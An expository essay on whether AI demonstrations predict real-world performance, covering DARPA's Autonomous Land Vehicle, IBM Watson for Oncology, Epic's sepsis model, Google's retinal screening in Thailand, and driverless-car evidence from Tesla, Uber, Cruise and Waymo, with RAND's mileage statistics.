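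DARPA argued that expert systems would help because people could change their rules quickly. Rules were quick to change, and XCON's maintainers changed them all the time. But before anyone can add a rule for a new tactic, someone has to notice the tactic and work out a response. Faster editing shortens the delay after the tactic first appears, but it doesn't help the pilots or gunners who face it first.

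### Counting rules

DARPA described the gap between existing and planned systems largely in terms of how many rules they had and how fast those rules fired. A rule "fires" when the program examines it and responds to it in a particular situation.

| System | Rules | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical expert system in 1983 | 2,000 | 50 to 100 firings a second |
| Navigation for the autonomous vehicle | 6,500 | 7,000 firings a second |
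| Naval battle management | 20,000 | 10 billion computer instructions a second |

By this estimate, the vehicle needed about three times as many rules as a typical system and had to run them 70 to 140 times as fast. Battle management needed ten times as many rules. These targets were demanding, but they seemed reachable with money and better chips.

The estimates for vision were more discouraging. A university robot that steered itself down corridors stopped after every metre and took 15 minutes to analyse the scene again. DARPA calculated that moving at walking pace would take about a thousand times more computing power, even without rough ground or higher speeds.

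Figures like these describe how large a system must be if the method works, but they can't show that it does. In 1954, Leon Dostert had made a similar calculation about translating Russian. DARPA was more careful, warning that its speeds were for comparison only and that later rules would be more complex. But it still had no way to estimate how many rules it takes to cover events nobody has thought of, and there may be no such number.

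### Unanticipated events

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, of the group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, based their objection on this point. Their assessment of the plan appeared in a computing journal in February 1985, and the magazine Computers and People reprinted it a few months later. They objected to automating critical decisions, not to the underlying research or to military projects as such.

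Their argument begins with an everyday case. Someone who gives a friend directions to a house does not mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres, because the friend will cope with those by drawing on a huge store of experience. People cannot say beforehand which part of that experience they will need, and Ornstein, Smith and Suchman concluded that nobody could write it all down as rules. An expert system would therefore lack it and might react bizarrely to unexpected events, which happen constantly in war, as DARPA itself had stressed.

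They supported this with the record of American missile warning systems, which had raised false alarms because of a moonrise, a flock of geese and a failing chip. Another time, an operator loaded a training tape on the wrong drive, and the system treated the simulated attack as real. People with common sense had caught each error in time, but they couldn't do so if machines had to respond faster than people could think.

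The argument applies most strongly to missile defence. DARPA had written that such a defence would probably have to rely almost completely on automation, and Cooper had told senators in 1984 that technology might prevent even a president from making a mistake. The argument is weaker against the pilot's associate and the naval system, which would mostly advise people who could ignore them. McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well under the same arrangement, although a pilot in combat has much less time than a doctor to question advice.

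The critics had good reason to doubt hand-written rules. Their wider doubts about AI have held up less well, since their example of a promise researchers had failed to keep was automatic translation, which has since improved greatly.

DARPA's plan already contained a partial answer. To guard against surprises in moving from laboratory experiments to real systems, DARPA required each of the three applications to "test the efficacy of the new technology at a realistic quantitative scale". This is a reasonable reply to the charge that the agency was assuming success, since it proposed to build prototypes and find out. A full-scale trial can show whether software with 20,000 rules runs fast enough. But it can show how the software copes with the unexpected only if the organisers let unexpected things happen, and DARPA had planned a series of demonstrations with set dates.

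### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The army's vehicle became the most publicly visible part of the program. In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle and run it at a site near Denver. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software, and other universities and companies worked on better methods for later versions.

The first demonstration was due in November 1985. DARPA then added another for May, possibly to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. Martin's engineers had no time for experimental parts, so they bought what was on the market and put it in a white fibreglass box ten feet high, on eight wheels, with a video camera at the front.

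The vehicle's software picked out the edges of the road in the camera's image, calculated a line of points down the middle and passed them to a second program as a model of the scene. That program compared the new model with earlier ones. If they agreed, it plotted a path, and a third program steered along it. If the new model looked wrong, or none arrived, the second program could create a substitute from stored data. The rules of the event allowed the vehicle to drive without vision for up to a quarter of the distance.

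In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of mostly straight, paved road in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. It drove 870 of those metres under visual control, and the second program overrode the vision software 18 times. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before.

The engineers had made a real advance and beaten their target. But the run was very weak evidence that a scout vehicle could cross 50 kilometres of open country. The road was known in advance and had clear edges, and the vehicle had no obstacles to avoid and no route to choose. Expert systems had also contributed very little, since at this stage the software's "Reasoning" component mainly checked each picture of the road against the previous one.

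More demonstrations followed. In November 1985 the vehicle successfully took a sharp curve, stopped at a junction, turned round and came back, this time with no substitute for vision. But between demonstrations its behaviour varied from month to month and even from run to run. It was confused by shadows, road repairs, dirt that heavy vehicles had tracked onto the tarmac, and the glitter of low autumn sun on polished pebbles in the surface. The first road-following method had worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. The second worked only on flat ground, the third could handle hills but not curves, and the fourth could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

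These inputs differed on a single test track that the engineers knew well, so one successful run could establish little even about the same road in another season.

### How the dates shaped the work

Martin's managers could not risk a public failure, so they put their effort into whatever the next event required. From the end of 1985, DARPA also added a yearly preview of the technology. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, the team ran more than 400 trials, including 60 runs of the whole track. One contractor's method for avoiding obstacles was so specific to roads that the company could not even test it in a car park.

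The speed targets did particular harm because some open problems in vision were best studied at low speed. The vehicle was also supposed to be a shared laboratory where university researchers could try risky ideas, but the engineers rarely had time to set up experiments that might contribute nothing to the next demonstration. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon worried that engineering and demonstrations would displace the program's scientific aims. His university got money for its own vehicle, Navlab, a converted van that moved at ten centimetres a second in its early trials.

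The demonstrations produced more than theatre. To meet the deadlines, people had to connect cameras, computers and steering into a machine that moved, which exposed problems nobody had met in a laboratory. By the summer of 1987 the vehicle had new hardware and was at last receiving software from the universities. A team from Hughes used it for the first cross-country drive in which an autonomous vehicle chose its own route from a digital map and its sensors, avoiding gullies, bushes and steep slopes. This was much closer to the scouting mission than anything on the paved track. At its formal demonstration in November, the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour, against a target of ten, and steered round plastic dustbins placed in the road.

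The next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's work but called the program "too much demo-driven". He said much of the company's effort went into shopping for existing techniques that would get it through the next event. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase. The army, the intended user, had shown little interest.

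Up to then the vehicle had passed its formal demonstrations, so anyone who read only the results would have expected the project to continue. The targets were ambitious, and the vision researchers DARPA consulted had thought the schedule too difficult. But Martin's engineers chose methods to suit exactly what each demonstration required, so a pass was weak evidence of how the vehicle would do anywhere else. Navlab's successors later drove on highways at up to 62 miles an hour. They used neural networks, which learn from examples and which the Strategic Computing program had largely disregarded, and they are part of the line of work that led to today's automated cars.

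### Where the military systems succeeded

The naval project did better. Developers set up their system near the operations centre at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data that the headquarters received, but kept it isolated so that it could not affect real operations. This was close to what engineers now call shadow running, in which a system works on live cases while nobody acts on its output. The navy decided what the programs should do, and experienced officers used the system under working conditions and told the developers what was wrong.

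One of those programs tracked which ships were ready and helped allocate them. That task is more like configuring computers than guessing an enemy's intentions, since the fleet's own records supply most of the facts. The trial installation gave the navy direct evidence of how the program performed in the target domain in peacetime, and the fleet came to use the installation as if it were a finished system. The trial could not show how the more ambitious programs would perform against an opponent who was trying to mislead them.

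Military logistics produced the quickest success. An exercise in November 1989 had exposed bottlenecks in the system for supporting American forces. In July 1990 two companies, working with an air force laboratory, showed officials an early version of a program for planning transport. The encyclopedia article *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool* recounts that the military asked for a prototype at once. The developers built a working one in eight weeks and delivered it to the US Transportation Command as Operation Desert Storm began in January 1991.

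The tool, DART, went from demonstration to wartime use in about six months, with far less formal evaluation than MYCIN had received. This was much safer than giving a program control of a battle, because DART helped planners schedule the movement of their own people and supplies, using information their own side held. A planner who saw a bad schedule could change it before anything left port.

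## How did a quiz-show win lead to cancer treatment advice?

MYCIN never reached a hospital ward, but a later system that advised doctors did, and its fame came from a television quiz. On 14 January 2011, IBM's computer Watson beat two human champions at Jeopardy!, an American show in which contestants race to answer clues on almost any subject. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls that the broadcast a month later made headlines around the world. Within four years, IBM was selling hospitals Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, although nobody had yet published a trial of its effect on patients.

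### How Watson answered a clue

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains how Watson handled a clue such as "In 1594 he took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia." Watson first analysed the sentence to identify the kind of answer needed, in this case a man. It then searched a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news and literature, and collected several hundred possible answers. A quick filter cut these to about 100. Watson searched again for each remaining candidate, adding the candidate's name to the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs graded the passages it found. The two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. A program that compared dates ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

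Other scorers looked at wording or grammar. One clue asked who had received a presidential pardon in 1974. The sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon" matches that clue's words equally well whether the answer is Ford or Nixon, so Watson also needed a program that could tell who had pardoned whom. Watson then combined all the scores into one estimate of how likely its best answer was to be right, using weights it had learned from old clues with known answers. It pressed the buzzer only if the estimate was high enough for the state of the game. Answering a clue took two hours on a single processor, so IBM spread the work over 2,500 processors and cut the time to between three and five seconds.

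IBM had better evidence of Watson's ability than the televised match. Before the match, Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that a small number of games could not measure the system's accuracy. They had instead tested Watson on more than 2,000 clues it had not seen before. It attempted about 70 per cent of them and got about 85 per cent of those right, which put it in the range of past human winners.

A quiz suits this method very well because nearly every clue has one short right answer, which everyone learns within seconds. The developers therefore had a huge supply of marked examples and could quickly test whether a change had helped. They ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years. Watson could also stay silent when its confidence was low, losing only the chance to score.

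The team also tested the method on questions from TREC, a government-run research competition. These were worded more simply than Jeopardy! clues. In 2008 Watson's accuracy was above 50 per cent on Jeopardy! but only about 35 per cent on TREC. The engineers then spent a few weeks adding components built for TREC and retraining the final ranking on TREC questions, and accuracy on TREC rose above 60 per cent. That beat two earlier systems built for TREC-style questions, one from IBM itself and one mainly from Carnegie Mellon University. The improvement depended heavily on having questions from the new domain with known answers.

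Cancer treatment has few of the clear questions, single correct answers and immediate results of a quiz show. Doctors record a patient's history in free text, with abbreviations and mistakes. Several treatments may be reasonable for the same patient, and specialists disagree about which is best. It can take years to learn how a patient did, and even then nobody knows how the same patient would have done on a different drug.

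### The Oncology Expert Advisor

IBM worked on two oncology projects. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston and IBM announced the first, the Oncology Expert Advisor, in October 2013, according to *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* (Becker's Hospital Review). The hospital put it on hold in late 2016. The University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, audited the project and found it had cost $62.1 million. *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (The Cancer Letter, 2017) reports that the hospital had skirted the university system's purchasing rules.

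The audit covered procurement, so it is not evidence that the advice was bad. Lynda Chin, who led the project, gave a more useful account in a September 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, which appears in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. She said that teaching a machine to read a medical record was "a lot harder than anyone thought", and that her team spent countless hours on it. The team also had too little data to find groups of patients who responded differently to a treatment, as Chin wanted to do. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients are too few for that, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more.

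One problem was that medical notes differ from quiz clues. A Jeopardy! writer polishes each clue so that a stranger can solve it, while a doctor often writes notes for colleagues who already know the patient. But delays, overspending and alleged mismanagement also helped end the cancer project, so its end alone doesn't show that Watson's abilities failed to transfer.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to develop the product it actually sold. Scientific American describes a training session on bladder cancer in which three of the hospital's specialists met with five IBM engineers. The doctors worked through invented scenarios, such as a cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, and decided which treatments the system should show in green (recommended), orange (worth considering) or red (not recommended). Large studies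 covered some scenarios, but for others the doctors had little evidence and relied on experience. In later sessions they would reinforce the training with real cases from their hospital.

The system learned from the preferences of Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors, not from whether those patients lived or died. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience was the next best thing to randomised trials. That is a reasonable view, since many patients elsewhere would be glad to have that hospital's opinion. But some customers thought they were getting more than one hospital's opinion. A doctor in Florida told patients that Watson's advice was "a worldwide consultation".

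The product also chose its answers differently from the quiz champion. On Jeopardy!, Watson searched a library and ranked candidate answers by the evidence it found. Watson for Oncology searched the literature too, but only for studies to show beside recommendations it had learned from the doctors who trained it. This may explain a complaint from Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea. Watson sometimes recommended a drug called a taxane for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and supported the advice with a study of patients whose cancer had. So even if the quiz win had shown that Watson's method would work in medicine, the product did not use that method to choose treatments.

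Expanding and updating the system was also slow. After nearly six years, it covered seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, the lead trainer, said that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had once changed within a week of a conference talk, and that Watson could not be updated nearly as fast.

### Agreement with doctors

Most of the published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, which is how often the system's advice for a hospital's past or present patients matched what the hospital's own doctors had chosen. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists results from India, Thailand and China, and *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* adds 250 patients from a hospital in Shanghai.

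| Country | Breast | Lung | Colon and rectal | Gastric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 93% | 96% | 81% colon, 93% rectal | no figure |
| Thailand | 76% | 91% | 89% | 78% |
| China | 79% | 97% | 91% (Shanghai) | no figure |

In an unpublished study at one Danish hospital, doctors agreed with Watson in only about 33 per cent of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy the system. The doctors thought it relied too heavily on American research. In China, the main reason for disagreement was cost. Watson, which was trained in New York, most often recommended a breast cancer treatment that South Korea's national insurance system did not cover.

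The figures also depend on what counts as agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from South Korea, China and India. It reported 81.5 per cent agreement when a match with either a green or an orange treatment counted, although its counts by cancer stage give 84 per cent. Agreement fell to 53 per cent when only green counted. Counting both colours, the paper's figures come to about 89 per cent for breast cancer and 58 per cent for gastric cancer.

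Even a very high agreement rate would be little evidence that patients benefited. If Watson and the doctors agreed about every patient, Watson's advice wouldn't change anyone's treatment. The doctors might save time or feel more confident, but no patient would live longer because of the advice. And if Watson recommended a better treatment than the doctors chose, the study would count that as a disagreement, just as it would count a mistake.

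A low rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. The Danish result shows that Watson did not fit local practice, but not whether Watson or the local doctors were right. The poor fit was still a good reason for that hospital not to buy it. MYCIN's evaluators handled this better by asking outside specialists to judge its prescriptions blind, alongside those of human doctors. Most of the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled either used no blinding or did not describe any.

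The highest agreement came from a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100 per cent of the time, which mostly reflects their lack of training to question them. Watson could also have done the most good there, because the hospital's patients would otherwise have relied on generalists. Comparing how patients there fared with and without the system would have been far more useful than another agreement study. In 2017 IBM said it was pursuing studies of the effect on patients but had not completed any.

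### IBM's defence

IBM replied that specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated the product before hospitals used it, that Chin's project was separate, and that customers could adapt the system to local drugs, costs and practices. Some customers did, including a hospital in Bangkok that added Japanese guidelines for gastric cancer. Its manager said, however, that doctors were not very interested in having the system repeat what they had just taught it.

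Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, rejected the idea that the company should have run a clinical trial first. He said that many accepted medical practices have never had one, and that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is weak because everyone knows what happens to people who jump without a parachute, and the benefit is large enough to see without a trial. With cancer drugs, good doctors often disagree about which of two treatments is better, and the difference may be a few months of life.

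The argument that Watson could save time is stronger. S. P. Somashekhar, a surgeon in India, said that a board of 20 doctors at his hospital typically took a week over its cases, and that it could not discuss five cases for every one it did. Within seconds, Watson gave the same advice as the board for the vast majority of patients. If Watson did as well on the cases the board never saw, it could have been useful without being better than any specialist. But a hospital would need to check Watson's advice on those cases separately, because a board may well choose to discuss cases that are unlike the rest.

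### Epic's sepsis model

A quiz and a cancer clinic differ in so many ways that trouble was likely. But a medical model can also do much worse than expected when the task stays the same and only the hospital changes. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software keeps the patient records of more than half of American hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

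In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their own hospital's records. This was an external validation, a test of a finished system on data that was not used to build it. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

| Measure | Result at Michigan |
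| --- | --- |
| Accuracy in ranking patients by risk (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.63, against 0.76 to 0.83 reported by Epic |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Share of all stays that set off an alert | 18% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 12% |
| Sepsis cases it caught where the patient had not received antibiotics in time | 183 (7%) |

The first measure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who will develop sepsis than to one who won't. Part of the gap arose because the two sides measured different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its start to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A score that rises after a doctor has begun treatment can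 look like an accurate prediction, but it comes too late to help. The Michigan team excluded scores recorded after clinicians had intervened.

That is more a problem of construct validity than of distribution shift, because the developer's figures partly measured whether the model could detect that doctors already suspected sepsis. A later Michigan study supports this reading. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87 per cent of the time over the whole hospital stay, but only 62 per cent of the time on data from earlier in the stay.

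According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's low alert threshold suited a team that wanted to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and the figure of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* gives Epic's other reply, that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might have missed. That is a real benefit if staff act on the alerts, but it amounts to one such patient for every 38 the model flagged.

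Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version. Some hospitals saw about what Epic had promised, but in at least one the model did slightly worse than chance.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and it is retrained on each hospital's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and beat the old version at every site.

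This time the developer's claim held up, but hospitals can't copy one another's settings. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. At those settings, between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. All four systems had retrained the model first, so the results do not cover hospitals that skip this step. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

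### Retinal screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy had a different problem. The disease damages the back of the eye and can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that results for normal-looking photographs typically took one to two weeks. Google's system could give a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90 per cent accuracy in the laboratory.

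Beede's team watched nurses use Google's system in 11 clinics over eight months. MIT Technology Review's article on the study, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. But the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. The system also had to upload every image over the clinics' slow internet connections. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

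Refusing to judge a blurred photograph is sensible, and McCarthy had complained that expert systems could not do this. Watson could decline a Jeopardy! clue with almost no penalty, but in Thailand each refusal sent a patient to a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. An accuracy score calculated only on images the system accepts would not count these extra visits.

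Google changed the procedure during the study. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside patients' records, so clinics no longer referred those patients automatically. Some nurses did very well with the system. One nurse, whom Beede called "unstoppable" with the tool, had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

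The system's skill at reading photographs did carry over. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected 91.4 per cent of the cases that threatened a patient's sight, while specialists who checked the same images detected 84.8 per cent. The two raised false alarms about equally often. Clinics referred 31.5 per cent of the patients to a specialist because of disease, poor eyesight or a photograph the system could not grade.

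## What did driving demonstrations show about driving among the public?

When Google's system rejected a blurred photograph, a Thai nurse could send the patient to a specialist. A driverless car often has to act within a second or two, before anyone can check its decision, and the pedestrians and drivers around it never agreed to take part in a trial. Developers have offered three main kinds of evidence that such cars are ready: films of cars driving themselves, races on closed courses, and measurements of how the cars perform in ordinary traffic.

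### Tesla's 2016 film

In October 2016 Tesla released a film of a Model X driving through city streets and along a highway, then parking. A caption said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, shared it as proof that "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)", as quoted by This Is Tucson.

In sworn testimony in July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, who directed Tesla's driver-assistance software, explained how the company made its video promoting self-driving. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), the video showed the car stopping at a red light and moving off at a green one, which Tesla's system could not do. Boing Boing (2023) reports that the car followed a route chosen beforehand and that human drivers intervened. One car hit a fence in Tesla's car park during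 attempts to make the video. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build rather than what was available to customers.

Tesla chose the route, the number of attempts and the footage. The 1954 translation program had at least produced its own output, within narrow limits. The system Tesla sold had not done what viewers saw, so the first premise of the inference was false.

Elluswamy testified in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla crashed in Mountain View, California, in 2018. Fortune (2023) reports that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel at impact and that he may have been playing a game on his phone. This doesn't show that Huang relied on the film or even saw it. But telling the public that the driver is there only for legal reasons is a bad way to introduce a system that needs the driver's constant attention.

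### DARPA's contests

DARPA cancelled its Autonomous Land Vehicle in 1988 and later returned to driverless cars by offering prizes for races. In the first race, in March 2004, the best entry covered less than eight miles of a 142-mile course across the Mojave Desert. In October 2005, 23 teams attempted a 132-mile desert course. All but one got further than the best entry of 2004, and five finished. Stanford's car won the $2 million prize, finishing in just under seven hours.

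Two hours before the 2005 start, the organisers gave each team the route as a long list of closely spaced satellite coordinates. A car had to find the drivable surface between those points and avoid obstacles, but it did not have to choose a route or deal with traffic.

The 2007 contest, on a disused air base in California, added traffic. Eleven cars had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours, obeying the state's traffic rules. They shared the roads with each other and with about 50 cars driven by professionals. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's came first. There were no pedestrians, cyclists or working traffic lights, and every human driver knew that the contest cars were driverless.

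These were real tests, since DARPA set the course and most of the early entries failed. They were much better evidence than the 1985 run near Denver, because the teams learned the exact route too late to tune a car to it. But nobody treated a win in 2007 as a reason to sell rides. Google hired several leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams, and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, 13 years after the contest.

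### Uber in Tempe

Several companies began testing on public roads with a person behind the wheel to take over when the software failed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents.

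The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. The software kept changing how it classified her, so it could not predict her path, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the car hit her. Uber had also built in a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid violent braking at false alarms, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

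Uber's self-driving SUV encountered a situation its designers had not planned for. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But Streetsblog USA notes that people had crossed there before and that the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet away.

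The difference in people mattered at least as much. Uber relied on the safety driver to handle what the software could not, but police found that she had been watching a television show. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The better a car drives, the harder it is for someone to keep watching it for hours, so a run of good driving can weaken the supervision that made that driving safe. Investigators call this automation complacency.

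Uber was still testing its software. It mistakenly assumed that an attentive person would make up for the software's gaps, and it did too little to check that the person was attentive. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board asked federal regulators to review automated test cars before allowing them on public roads.

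### Cruise in San Francisco

By the autumn of 2023, cars operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had driven several million miles with nobody behind the wheel. In August, California had allowed the company to charge for rides in San Francisco around the clock. On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

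Pulling out of traffic is a good response to most collisions. In this one, the inputs were very unusual, and the task had changed from driving to deciding whether it was safe to move. A human driver would probably have known that someone was under the car, or would have got out to look. The Cruise car had nobody on board who could check. The wrong choice could also do far more harm here than after the minor bumps for which the rule worked well.

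Opponents played no part in either crash, though protesters in San Francisco had found that summer that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise had also lost the state's trust, so its collapse is not a clean measure of how its cars drove.

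### How many miles are enough?

Fatal crashes are so rare that even millions of miles of driving provide little evidence of how often a car will cause one. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do.

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a rate of r per mile, and each mile carries the same independent risk. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − r, so the chance of getting through n miles is

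(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below r, the run must be so long that a fleet with rate r would complete it without a death only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r.

About 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring a modest improvement over human drivers would take far more, and Kalra and Paddock's largest figures run to hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe before it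 goes on sale.

The formula treats all miles as alike, so the result applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer intends an automated car to work. If 2 million of the 275 million miles were in fog, for example, they would rule out only a death rate in fog above about 150 per 100 million miles, which is more than a hundred times the human average for all conditions. A company that adds foggy roads to its service therefore starts with almost no statistical evidence about them, even if its cars have driven many miles elsewhere.

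Some people take the size of these numbers as a reason to deploy earlier. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that cars might reach human standards sooner, and save more lives in the end, if companies put them on the road before they were perfect. It also suggests that an early crash could turn the public against the whole industry. A developer can limit that risk by starting in a small domain and measuring events that are more common than deaths.

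### Waymo, city by city

Waymo has followed roughly this course. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. On its safety page, Waymo says it checks each new hardware and software version against acceptance criteria and makes a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence, before letting the cars drive without a human driver. The page describes these criteria only in general terms, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are.

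By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from 96 million a year earlier. EVMagz breaks down the mileage by city. The table compares the cars' rate of crashes in which anyone was hurt with the rate for human drivers in the same places.

| City | Driverless miles by June 2025 (millions) | Driverless miles by June 2026 (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
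| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 46.4 | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 29.9 | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 16.5 | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 3.2 | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | no figure | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 96 | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate stayed between 0.52 and 0.86 in every city, while the human rate varied more than threefold. The Austin and Atlanta rows are the most useful because Waymo went there after building its record elsewhere, and its cars did about as well as before. Austin's rate is more reliable than Atlanta's, which is based on only about seven crashes. These results are transfer in the sense used here, and the rates show its degree. They don't quite show that the software can work unaided in an unfamiliar city, since Waymo prepares for each one, much as hospitals had to retrain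 Epic's second sepsis model on their own patients.

The comparison is fairly careful. Waymo takes its own crash data from reports that federal rules require, and counts every crash regardless of fault. It takes human crash data from police records and adjusts for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, though it can't adjust for the time of day.

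Waymo's safety gains varied by type of crash. At human crash rates, it would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88. This difference makes sense because careful driving can keep a car from entering an intersection at the wrong moment but does less to prevent another vehicle from hitting it from behind.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS (an outside research institute funded by insurers), found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

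Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because it has too few miles. Its total is close to the 275-million-mile benchmark, but that benchmark assumes no deaths and uses an average death rate that includes rural highways. Waymo also pools miles from many versions of its software, so early miles are evidence about today's cars only if the newer versions drive at least as well.

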